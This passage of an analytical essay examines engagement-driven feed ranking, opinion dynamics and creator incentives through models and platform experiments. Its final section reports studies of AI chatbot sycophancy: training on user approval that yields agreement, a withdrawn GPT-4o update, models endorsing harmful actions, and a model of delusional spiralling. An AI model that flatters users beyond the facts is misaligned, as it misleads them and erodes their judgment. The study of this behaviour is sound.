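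### What companies can measure in two weeks

Companies usually judge a change to a feed with an A/B test, which compares a random group of users who see the new version with everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that the tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks. Teams also have six- to twelve-month goals, which companies measure against a group of users who don't receive the new features.

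Advertising makes the short tests more persuasive. When viewing time falls, revenue falls immediately, and listed companies report that revenue every quarter. A manager who proposes a Mixed feed can offer only a forecast of its benefits.

Platforms' own experiments show that early results can point the wrong way. Cunningham and colleagues collect three cases from YouTube and Facebook.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
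|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed measures of quality from some users' ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | More users retained |

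Google found the same pattern in search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company isolated what users had learned. It showed two groups different advertisements for about three months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference had to come from a change in the users, such as a habit of ignoring advertisements. In short tests, showing more advertisements could appear to bring in more money, but bad advertisements taught people not to click. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for the business.

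The design of a test can hide a benefit however long the test runs. A platform that shows people new or obscure videos tends to lose engagement at first, but it may discover good videos that it can then show to everyone. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups draw on the same stock of videos, so the control group shares the benefit and the comparison misses it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this on a large short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users. In the group that explored, about 50% more videos became popular over three months. In a separate test, they withheld part of the stock from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users in that group fell, and the fall grew over time.

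Tastes may take even longer to develop. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight imagines an algorithm testing early hip-hop on disco fans in 1978. The fans needed to hear the music several times before they liked it, so a short test would correctly predict low engagement and the platform would drop it. In Knight's model, a less accurate system can serve listeners better in the long run because its mistakes expose them to styles they would come to enjoy. Ana might likewise need to read several shopkeepers before she found any of them interesting.

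Longer measurement doesn't always favour a less engaging feed, and can show that engagement-based ranking is even more profitable than it first seemed. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. A separate experiment in 2020 found an average fall of 20% over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

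The reported cases in which an initial loss became a gain are probably also a biased sample, since companies and former employees are more likely to describe these than losses that continued. The cases concern clickbait, tabloid videos, advertisements and unfamiliar clips. They show that short tests can mislead, but not that a feed with well-made posts that oppose users' views would eventually benefit the platform.

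### A loss for 26 weeks and a gain afterwards

The feed game can show why the period over which a company judges a change matters. The platform earns 6 in the comfortable outcome, 4 from a Mixed feed that users merely accept, and 7 from one they explore. Suppose these are weekly amounts and users take 26 weeks to start exploring. If the platform switches to the Mixed feed, it earns 2 less each week for the first 26 weeks, a total of 52. It then earns 1 more each week, so it needs another 52 weeks to recover the loss and breaks even after 78 weeks.

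| Period judged | Total gain or loss from switching |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −4 |
| 13 weeks | −26 |
| 26 weeks | −52 |
| 52 weeks | −26 |
| 78 weeks | 0 |
| 104 weeks | +26 |

By this measure, the change would fail every launch test and miss every team goal that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If users switched at a steady rate over a full year instead of all at once, the platform would still be 26 behind after 52 weeks and would still break even in week 78.

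Now consider a firm that cares about the indefinite future but values later income less. Let δ be its weekly discount factor, the value today of 1 received next week, and let h = δ²⁶ be the factor for half a year. The loss over the first 26 weeks is worth 2(1 − h)/(1 − δ) today, and the permanent gain after that is worth h/(1 − δ). The firm should switch if

h > 2(1 − h), or h > 2/3

The factor for a full year is h², so it has to exceed 4/9, or about 0.44. A firm would refuse the Mixed feed only if it valued a dollar next year at less than about 44 cents today. Such a firm would also turn down an investment that returned 100% a year. On these numbers, almost any sensible owner would want the Mixed feed, but a team that has to show results within 78 weeks would not.

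The owner's decision is harder if nobody knows whether users will respond. Suppose the company can go back to the Agreeable feed after 26 weeks if users haven't responded, and that it values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The trial is still worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 11%, assuming the gain lasts forever. If rivals copied the feed and wiped out the advantage after a year, the company would at best break even.

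A company could also avoid most of the expense by giving the Mixed feed to a random 1% of users for two years. Unlike a trial on one visit in ten, this would give those users a reason to change their habits. Facebook's two-year experiment shows that companies can run such tests. The test would still not measure the effect that Su and colleagues found, because few people would write thoughtful posts for an audience of 1%. Someone would also have to defend two years of poor early figures, probably to several managers in turn.

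### Firullo's "cursed equilibrium"

Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student in information science at Cornell University, describes how a feed can harm a user without anyone being greedy or impatient. In Rand and Hendrix (2025), *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, she recalls using Instagram while struggling with an eating disorder. She opened it for entertainment and got an endless supply of videos about exercise and healthy recipes. Each was harmless alone, so moderators had no reason to remove any of them, but together they made her condition worse.

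Firullo argues that engagement-based ranking treats obsession as enjoyment. A person who can't look away produces a stronger signal than one who is mildly pleased, so the software supplies more of the same, which deepens the obsession and strengthens the signal. She calls this loop a cursed equilibrium. In Kleinberg's terms, the platform attributes a long visit to a high q when the cause is a high p.

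Eyster and Rabin (2005) had already given the phrase a technical meaning in *Cursed Equilibrium*, for games in which players have private information. Each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know.

Ana wants a second-hand bicycle. Half the bicycles in her city are good and worth $400 to her, and half are bad and worth $100. At a price of $200, owners of bad bicycles sell and owners of good ones don't. If Ana is fully cursed, she knows that half of all owners will sell but ignores that their decision depends on the bicycle's quality. She values any bicycle on offer at the average of $250, so she expects to gain $50 but loses $100. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes such a player as someone who reasons correctly about the wrong game, here one in which every bicycle is worth $250.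 It also cites an experiment in which people bid against computer players that copied those people's own past bids. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed players simply hold false beliefs about how others behave.

A platform cursed in this sense would predict viewing times accurately but fail to consider what they reveal about the user's state of mind. This somewhat resembles Firullo's account, in which the user has private information and the platform handles it badly. But Eyster and Rabin's players infer too little from what others do, whereas Firullo's algorithm in effect wrongly treats long viewing as a sign of enjoyment. Her loop also escalates over time, which their definition doesn't require.

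The term Knight uses, "self-confirming equilibrium," fits Firullo's loop better. In such an equilibrium, a platform's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way, so its data never reveal the mistake. If Instagram showed Firullo recipes and she watched them, its forecast was right every time. Only a different feed could have shown that she would have preferred something else.

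Firullo offers this as a hypothesis based partly on her own experience, and the interview reports no data to test it. She also believes the harm is unintended, because companies want users to come back and happy users do. But Allcott and colleagues report that a court decision in March 2026 found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Both explanations can be true of different features. They affect the third premise differently, because a company that has misread its users would gain from discovering its mistake, while one that profits from compulsive use might prefer to change nothing.

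### Don't companies already care about retention?

A critic could reply that this picture of short-sighted companies is out of date. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day but also withholds all the changes from one group of users to measure the changes' combined effect over longer periods. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop used surveys about individual posts to help rank their feeds. Google went further with its advertisements, using a model that predicts long-term effects from what the company can measure quickly, so that it doesn't have to wait months for each decision (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015, *Focus on the Long-Term*).

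Companies have also given up engagement when they expected to benefit. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications by targeting those that would make a difference, and saw no decline in engagement. Su and colleagues tested a ranking system that favoured videos for which its predictions were uncertain, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily over six weeks. Short tests alone therefore do not prevent platforms from changing.

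Retention is a poor guide to welfare. In Kleinberg's model, Ana returns whenever a visit has any positive value for her. If moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of her evening falls from 9 to 1, but she still opens the app every day and views eight more items per visit than before. Retention and engagement would look healthy until just before she quit. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier and a large platform might notice, but it would learn little about those who stayed.

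Surveys are a better measure of what users want on reflection, but most people never answer them, so platforms have to predict the answers. One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, where 1 would be perfect. Participants also agreed that there is no standard way to find the ranking weights that would keep the most users over the long term. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

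The models that convert quick measurements into long-term forecasts have a related weakness, because building one requires data from earlier long studies. Google had already run a series of them on changes to its advertisements. No comparable public series exists for feeds that show people good arguments against their own views. The closest large test is probably Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which demoted like-minded sources on Facebook for three months. If users need 26 weeks to respond to a Mixed feed, that experiment would have ended halfway through that period, before any benefit appeared.

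## Does the pattern survive disturbance?

The fourth premise is that people and platforms would go back to their old habits after a disturbance. Some researchers examine this with models in which a feed and its users keep adjusting to each other. Others change one side of a real platform for a few weeks and watch how the other side responds. An experiment that ends too soon can't show whether people would have gone back.

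### How a feed and an opinion change each other

In the feed game, Ana could change her habits, but her views stayed the same. Closed-loop models let both change. The software learns from what users do, what they watch shifts their opinions, and those opinions affect what they do next. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe such a model for endless video feeds like TikTok's.

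Each user has an opinion x between −1, complete opposition to some proposal, and 1, complete support. Videos come in k kinds, with stances at even intervals over the same range. At each step, every user receives one video, with stance c, and four things happen:

1. The user likes the video, dislikes it or does neither. A like is most probable when c is close to x.
2. The user watches a fraction of it, w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xc)). This is more than half if the video takes the user's side and less than half if it takes the other.
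3. The user's opinion moves to 0.9[wc + (1 − w)x] + 0.1x₀, where x₀ is the opinion they started with.
4. The software gives each kind of video a score for that user and uses the scores to pick the next one.

The score is

P = (1 − ω)(A + B)/2 + ωC

Here A is the share of past showings that this user liked, B rises with how much of such videos the user watches, and C is that kind's share of everyone's recent likes. The weight ω sets how much popularity counts relative to personal history. Another setting determines how strictly the software follows the scores, from picking almost at random to nearly always picking the top scorer.

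Suppose Ana starts at 0.4 on closing the city centre to cars and gets a video with a stance of 0.8. She watches 83% of it, and her opinion moves to 0.70. A video at −0.8 would have held her for only 17% of its length and moved her to 0.22. If the software keeps sending videos at 0.8, her opinion settles where the update rule no longer changes it:

x* = (0.9wc + 0.1x₀)/(0.9w + 0.1)

For Ana this is about 0.76. If one video at −0.8 appears in her feed, she watches 5% of it and her opinion falls to 0.66, but the next friendly video brings it back to 0.75. Her opinion is therefore stable as long as the recommendations stay the same.

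Part of this stability is assumed, because the term 0.1x₀ pulls users towards their original opinion after any shock. The model also leaves out distrust. In it, a shopkeeper who starts at −0.4 and sees only the videos at 0.8 would end up at 0.67, firmly supporting the closure. Members of Nguyen's echo chambers expect outsiders to lie, so they would be unlikely to change their minds so easily.

### When opinions stay put, gather or split

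Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users over 1,000 steps and repeated each simulation 50 times. The outcome depended mainly on which videos were available and how much popularity counted.

| Setting | What happened to opinions |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of video, both extreme | Split towards −1 and 1 |
| Three to nine kinds | Gathered around one viral kind, often a neutral one |
| Eleven or more kinds | Mostly stayed where they began |
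| Eleven kinds, personal history counts more than popularity | Became more extreme |
| Eleven kinds, popularity counts more than personal history | Moved towards the middle |

In the first three rows, popularity and personal history count equally. The third row is the closest to a comfortable information space, because there is enough variety for everyone to receive videos near their own view. But this outcome also depends on how strictly the software follows its scores. With 21 kinds of video and a very strict setting, opinions ended up about a third more spread out in a population that began mostly neutral, while a population that began divided became slightly less divided.

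These results don't support a general claim that feedback loops polarise people, or that they have no effect on them. Some of the gathering also comes from the formula for viewing time. A neutral video has c = 0, so everyone watches half of it, even neutral users who agree with it completely. Davidson and Ye acknowledge this limitation. They also didn't disturb the simulated populations after they settled, so the simulations show where opinions end up from two starting points, but not whether opinions return there after a shock.

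*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop that reaches a stable but bad equilibrium. A small initial difference between two groups grows until the population is polarised. As a remedy, the paper suggests occasionally recommending content that differs from the user's opinion. Other systems may not settle. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), a platform balances engagement against reducing harms such as polarisation, using agreement between recommendations and opinions as a proxy for engagement. For some weightings of these goals, the platform's best policy no longer guarantees stable opinions, and a best policy may not exist.

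### Creators as a third player

These models hold the supply of content fixed, but content creators pay close attention to what the ranking rewards. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) recounts that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned in 2018 that an update to Facebook's feed was boosting junk and divisive material. In Poland, the same update led to more negative political messaging.

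Hron and colleagues model this competition as an exposure game. Each creator chooses what kind of content to make, the software is more likely to show users content that matches their tastes, and a creator's payoff is the share of users' attention they capture. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) changes the payoff to engagement, so a creator also gains more from users who like the content more. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, every creator in a Nash equilibrium focuses on a single feature of users' tastes.

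Creators also spread out over different features, as a simple example shows. Suppose that in Ana's city 600 people want videos about cycling, 300 about shops and 100 about parking. Ten creators compete for them, and the software divides each group equally among the creators who serve it. If six creators choose cycling, three choose shops and one chooses parking, each gets 100 viewers. No creator would then gain by switching. For example, a cycling creator who switched to shops would share 300 viewers with three others and get 75.

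This equilibrium also survives a disturbance. If two cycling creators switch to shops, the five shop creators get only 60 viewers each, while one who moved to cycling would get 120. Two of them move to cycling, which restores the original division. A creator who made videos for both cyclists and shopkeepers would compete with specialists in each subject. Competition among creators can therefore help to keep feeds comfortable, although specialising in a subject is not the same as taking one side on it. The features in Acharya and colleagues' work are mathematical patterns in ratings, and needn't correspond to any subject or political camp.

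Showing people more varied content can lead creators to make more similar content. Suppose the software showed every creator to 100 randomly chosen people. A cycling video would interest 60 of them, a video about shops 30 and one about parking 10, so all ten creators would make cycling videos. In simulations based on film ratings, Acharya and colleagues found that content became more alike as the software chose what to show more randomly. Hron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for exposure. They add that ordinary A/B tests are unlikely to reveal this effect, because companies can't easily put creators into separate groups and creators take time to adapt.

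Creators don't always settle on one kind of content. Acharya and colleagues tested a procedure in which creators take turns switching to their best response. It reached an equilibrium in 269 of 360 cases when the software showed each user only the best match, and in all 360 when the software allowed moderate randomness. Hron and colleagues prove that some exposure games have no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one kind of content, so creators could keep changing their content forever to win one another's audiences.

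Both of these models hold users' tastes fixed. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) let users and creators influence each other. They prove that if each user stays with the same creator, users' opinions reach a steady state, even though creators adapt to their audiences. If users have no social ties, creators never change, and the software always picks the creator with the closest views, each user settles on one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's view. Friends with other views pull the user away from it. In simulations, basing recommendations on the average opinion of people up to three social steps away from the user weakened the opinion clusters with little loss of satisfaction.

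*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that an experiment altering a few thousand feeds for some weeks would miss how creators respond to feed algorithms. Creators learn which messages spread, and what they then make changes the supply for everyone, but they would have no reason to react to such an experiment.

### When quality depends on who is looking

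Creators also decide how much effort to put in. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) studies how this decision interacts with users' habits. Creators make either good content, which takes effort, or poor content, which takes none, and earn the same amount per view either way. Users either search for good content, which also takes effort, or watch whatever comes up. Within each group, people gradually copy whichever strategy does better, as in the replicator dynamics.

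In one of their numerical examples, 20 creators make one item each and 100 users have time for ten. A good item is worth 3 more to a user than a poor one, and searching costs 2. Searching pays best when half of the items are good, because a searcher then sees ten good items where a passive user sees about five, a gain of 15. In general, with m items, time for a fraction σ of them and a quality gap b, good content can survive only if

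mσ(1 − σ)b > cost of searching

If making good content takes effort equal in value to two views, there is a stable equilibrium in which 93% of creators make good content although only about 4% of users search for it. A few searchers are enough because they give all their views to good items. When quality falls, users gain more from searching, so more of them do it and effort is rewarded again. The two shares therefore swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts.

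A second equilibrium, in which no users search and no creators make an effort, is always stable. Users have no reason to search if there is nothing good to find, and creators get no extra views for their effort if nobody searches. In this example, if fewer than 6.7% of creators make an effort and fewer than 3.7% of users search, both shares fall to zero. This resembles the coordination failure in the feed game, where Ana had little reason to seek other views while the platform served an Agreeable feed.

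But quality is different from agreeableness, since a well-made documentary can still agree with Ana's views. The model also has no ranking algorithm. It therefore shows that low effort on both sides can persist after a small shock, but not that comfortable content can.

### Sorting without a ranking algorithm

If a pattern can arise without ranking, removing the ranking may not end it. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) adapts the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods to online groups. The model places 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, at random in 20 groups. At each step, one person has ten encounters with members of their group. If the share who agree with them is at or below a threshold, they move to another group chosen at random.

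With a threshold of 12%, people stay as long as two of their ten encounters are with someone who agrees. The groups still become almost completely uniform. Each person who leaves makes their side a smaller minority, so its remaining members are more likely to leave too. A uniform group is hard to disturb, because a newcomer with the other opinion meets nobody who agrees and soon moves on.

The title overstates what the model shows, because people who leave when almost nobody agrees with them do have a preference for similarity, though a very weak one. Group size also matters. In a large, evenly mixed group, each person would have about a 1% chance of leaving at any one step. But Törnberg's groups have five members on average, and if opinions are random, a member of a five-person group has a 1-in-16 chance of disagreeing with all four others. Larger groups would probably take longer to tip.

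Törnberg suggests that filtering might even help keep groups mixed. Suppose a local forum has both cyclists and drivers, and its software shows each member more posts by people who agree with them. Fewer members would feel outnumbered, so fewer would leave. The forum would stay mixed, though each member would see less from people who disagree with them.

A uniform group is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm made it uniform, and equally weak evidence that its members wanted uniformity. But Törnberg's argument doesn't rule out that the ranked feeds of X or Facebook make groups uniform. When Ana unfollows a driver there, nobody else's feed becomes more one-sided, so the chain of departures never starts. Törnberg concludes that the effect is unlikely on networks where people follow individual accounts. Experiments provide better evidence about those networks.

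### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2020, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the US election. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In the same project, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content users saw from like-minded sources and also detected no such effect. The results are from two platforms as they were six years ago. Both experiments also took away something users had already lived with for years, a limitation that a newer experiment has made clearer.

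In their seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others to switch the opposite way. About a quarter of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed, and the rest the algorithmic one. The table shows the effects of switching, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
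|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A smaller sample can't explain the difference, because the comparison for switching it off had three times as many participants.

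Gauthier and colleagues argue that this happens because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and those who had switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers calculated that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps the list of accounts it helped to build, so much of its influence remains. A law that only gives users a chronological option would leave those lists in place.

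The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns compare different people, who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in unrecorded ways, such as a stronger wish for control. The participants were also paid to keep their assigned setting, so we don't know which feed they would have gone back to on their own.

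The results only partly fit the idea of comfort. The algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%, which is unlikely to have pleased them. But the change in views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to such posts. The algorithm showed them more of what they were already inclined to believe, and their views moved further in that direction.

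### A random feed in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger disturbance on a platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users in India. In February 2023 the platform, which Kalra calls TipTop, replaced the personalised feeds of a random 1% of these users, about two million people, with posts chosen without regard to their tastes. Another 3% served as a control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one. Kalra analysed the 231,814 users who used the platform in Hindi and had been active beforehand, 63,041 of whom received the unpersonalised feed.

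In the first month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which Kalra identified with Google's software for detecting abusive language. They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts. Kalra estimates that giving everyone the random feed would have cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (just under $50,000) in advertising revenue that month.

The averages hide a large difference between users. Kalra ranked people by how much of their earlier feed had been toxic.

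| | Most toxic fifth | Least toxic fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen in a month with the usual feed | 38 | 10 |
| Change with the random feed | −49% | +3 posts |
| Change in all posts viewed | −23% | No decline |

Many of the toxic posts attacked India's Muslim minority, so for people who liked them, the usual feed was comfortable in the sense used here. When a random feed replaced it, these users resisted. They shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Users with the random feed also searched more, but this made little difference because posts found by searching were only 0.01% of those viewed. The survey showed no difference in political attitudes between the random-feed and control groups, and its sample was large enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

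Kalra explains this behaviour with a game between the platform and each user. Let p be the share of toxic posts that suits the user's taste and q the share in the feed. The platform chooses q to maximise the number of posts viewed, and the user decides how much to view and what to share. Viewing falls as q moves away from p in either direction, so the platform's best choice is

q = p

In equilibrium, then, the feed matches the user's taste exactly. The share of toxic posts among those the user passes on is

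s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

where θ measures how far the feed influences the user. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If someone's taste is for 10% toxic posts and the platform halves the share in the feed to 5%, the toxic share of what they pass on falls only to about 9%.

This is the comfortable equilibrium in its purest form. It would survive any temporary shock because p never changes, so the platform would return to q = p as soon as it could. But the experiment doesn't test that prediction. Kalra assumes that the platform and its users were in equilibrium beforehand and uses earlier behaviour to measure users' tastes. Kalra also assumes that those tastes are fixed, and the survey gives some support for this.

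The experiment shows that a platform that abandons personalisation on its own loses engagement, as the third premise requires. It is weaker evidence about agreeable content, because a random feed is full of posts that are merely irrelevant, such as greetings shown to people who want cookery. Ana would probably leave such a feed sooner than one with the shopkeepers' best arguments.

Kalra's finding that users resisted change can be reconciled with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that users changed. TipTop took personalisation away, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in views when X users lost the algorithm. Unlike X users, people on TipTop seldom follow one another, so a feed there has no list of accounts through which its influence could build up and last.

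### Persistence and stability

Suppose Ana tries X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks, follows three campaigners and then goes back to her chronological feed, where their posts still appear. This is persistence, meaning that the effect of a shock continues after the shock ends. Stability would mean a return to earlier behaviour. Lasting changes in follows or beliefs are therefore evidence against such a return, although Ana's new feed may be just as comfortable as her old one.

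An unchanged belief also does not show that an equilibrium is stable. If Ana's opinion of the closure stays the same through three months of a different feed, she may still have formed new reading habits, and the platform may have found a more profitable way to rank her posts. The experiments measured different things, and most of them kept at least one side from readjusting.

| Experiment | What lasted | Could both sides readjust? |
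|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Political attitudes, through three months without ranking | No |
| X, 2023 | Follows and policy views, through seven weeks without the algorithm | No |
| TipTop, 2023 | Political attitudes and most sharing habits, despite a random feed | Only users |
| Digital addiction study, 2020 | Part of a new habit, six weeks after payments ended | Yes, after the payments |

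The study in the last row comes closest to testing whether the pattern returns after a disturbance. Six weeks after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use social media less, nearly four-fifths of the reduction had disappeared. We would expect this from a stable pattern with some effect of habit, but the result concerns how long people spent on social media, not what they saw there.

A similar test for comfortable feeds would give people a Mixed feed long enough for some to start seeking other views. Researchers would then let participants choose their own settings, let the software learn from them again, and record whether agreeable content regained its old share. Kalra collected data for three months after TipTop's random feed ended, which could answer part of this question, but the published usage results cover only the first month of the experiment.

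## AI chatbots that agree with their users

A feed can show Ana only what somebody has already posted, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes each reply for her, so it never runs out of agreeable material. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. If she types that the city is right to close its centre to cars, the reply can repeat her reasons and add some she hadn't thought of. Sycophancy is the tendency of such models to agree with, validate or flatter their users beyond what the facts warrant.

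The feed game changes when a chatbot answers each user individually. In the original game, Ana's payoff fell from 5 to 4 if she sought other views under an Agreeable feed, because she had to find them elsewhere. With a chatbot, she can ask what a shopkeeper would say and read an answer within seconds. If this raised her payoff for seeking other views above 5, the comfortable outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. Her request also changes her own answer at once, even if 400,000 other people keep their habits. But she doesn't control how the company trains the model, and that training affects the replies to everyone who doesn't ask for the other side.

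### How approval turns into agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will like. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on this prediction. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) says that sycophancy emerges naturally from this method, because users often reward answers they find agreeable and engage more with agreeable chatbots.

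Even a slight taste for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose people prefer an agreeing answer to an equally good critical one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference r in predicted approval satisfies

0.55 = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), so r ≈ 0.2

Training usually maximises predicted approval minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If agreeing with the user raises predicted approval by r, and the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(r/β). With r = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88% of the time afterwards. These numbers are only illustrative, because real answers differ in many other ways and companies also train for accuracy and safety.

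OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A BBC headline cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) called the updated chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had helped to weaken the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, which was another case of a short test giving a misleading result.

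The withdrawal shows that a provider can reverse course alone and quickly. But OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the earlier versions were hardly neutral. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot on a November 2024 version for the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they had to add a second step to remove leftover validation from its replies. The withdrawal therefore seems to have reduced agreement only to its usual level.

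### Do users reward agreement?

Cheng and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users. They measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people, who endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions described in 6,560 statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful behaviour.

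The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This figure seems to be the average across the three collections, two of which consist of cases where approval is hard to defend. It is good evidence that models approve of things they shouldn't, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

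The same researchers ran three experiments on 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The table shows the effect of affirmation compared with criticism.

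| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

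Users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and a provider that wants them back has a reason to supply one, so both have an incentive to maintain a comfortable equilibrium. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct this. But participants only said they intended to return, and the experiments compared the agreeable chatbot with one that disapproved of them. There was no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. As with slanted newspapers, people may have been avoiding hostility more than seeking agreement.

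Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then to pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

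In a separate study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these chatbots over three weeks or had none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew over time. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with them as before. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The effects are small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. But the results suggest how agreement could sustain itself, by making the alternatives a little less attractive with each comforting conversation.

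### How a rational user can spiral

Some people have become certain of outlandish things after long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300. Chandra and colleagues ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly from what they read.

Suppose that closing the centre to cars actually hurts trade, and that Ana starts out undecided. In the model, each round of conversation has four steps:

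1. Ana states a view, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the closure helps trade, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, the reply is sycophantic and presents whatever best supports the view Ana has just stated, even if it is false. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random.
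4. Ana updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply is impartial.

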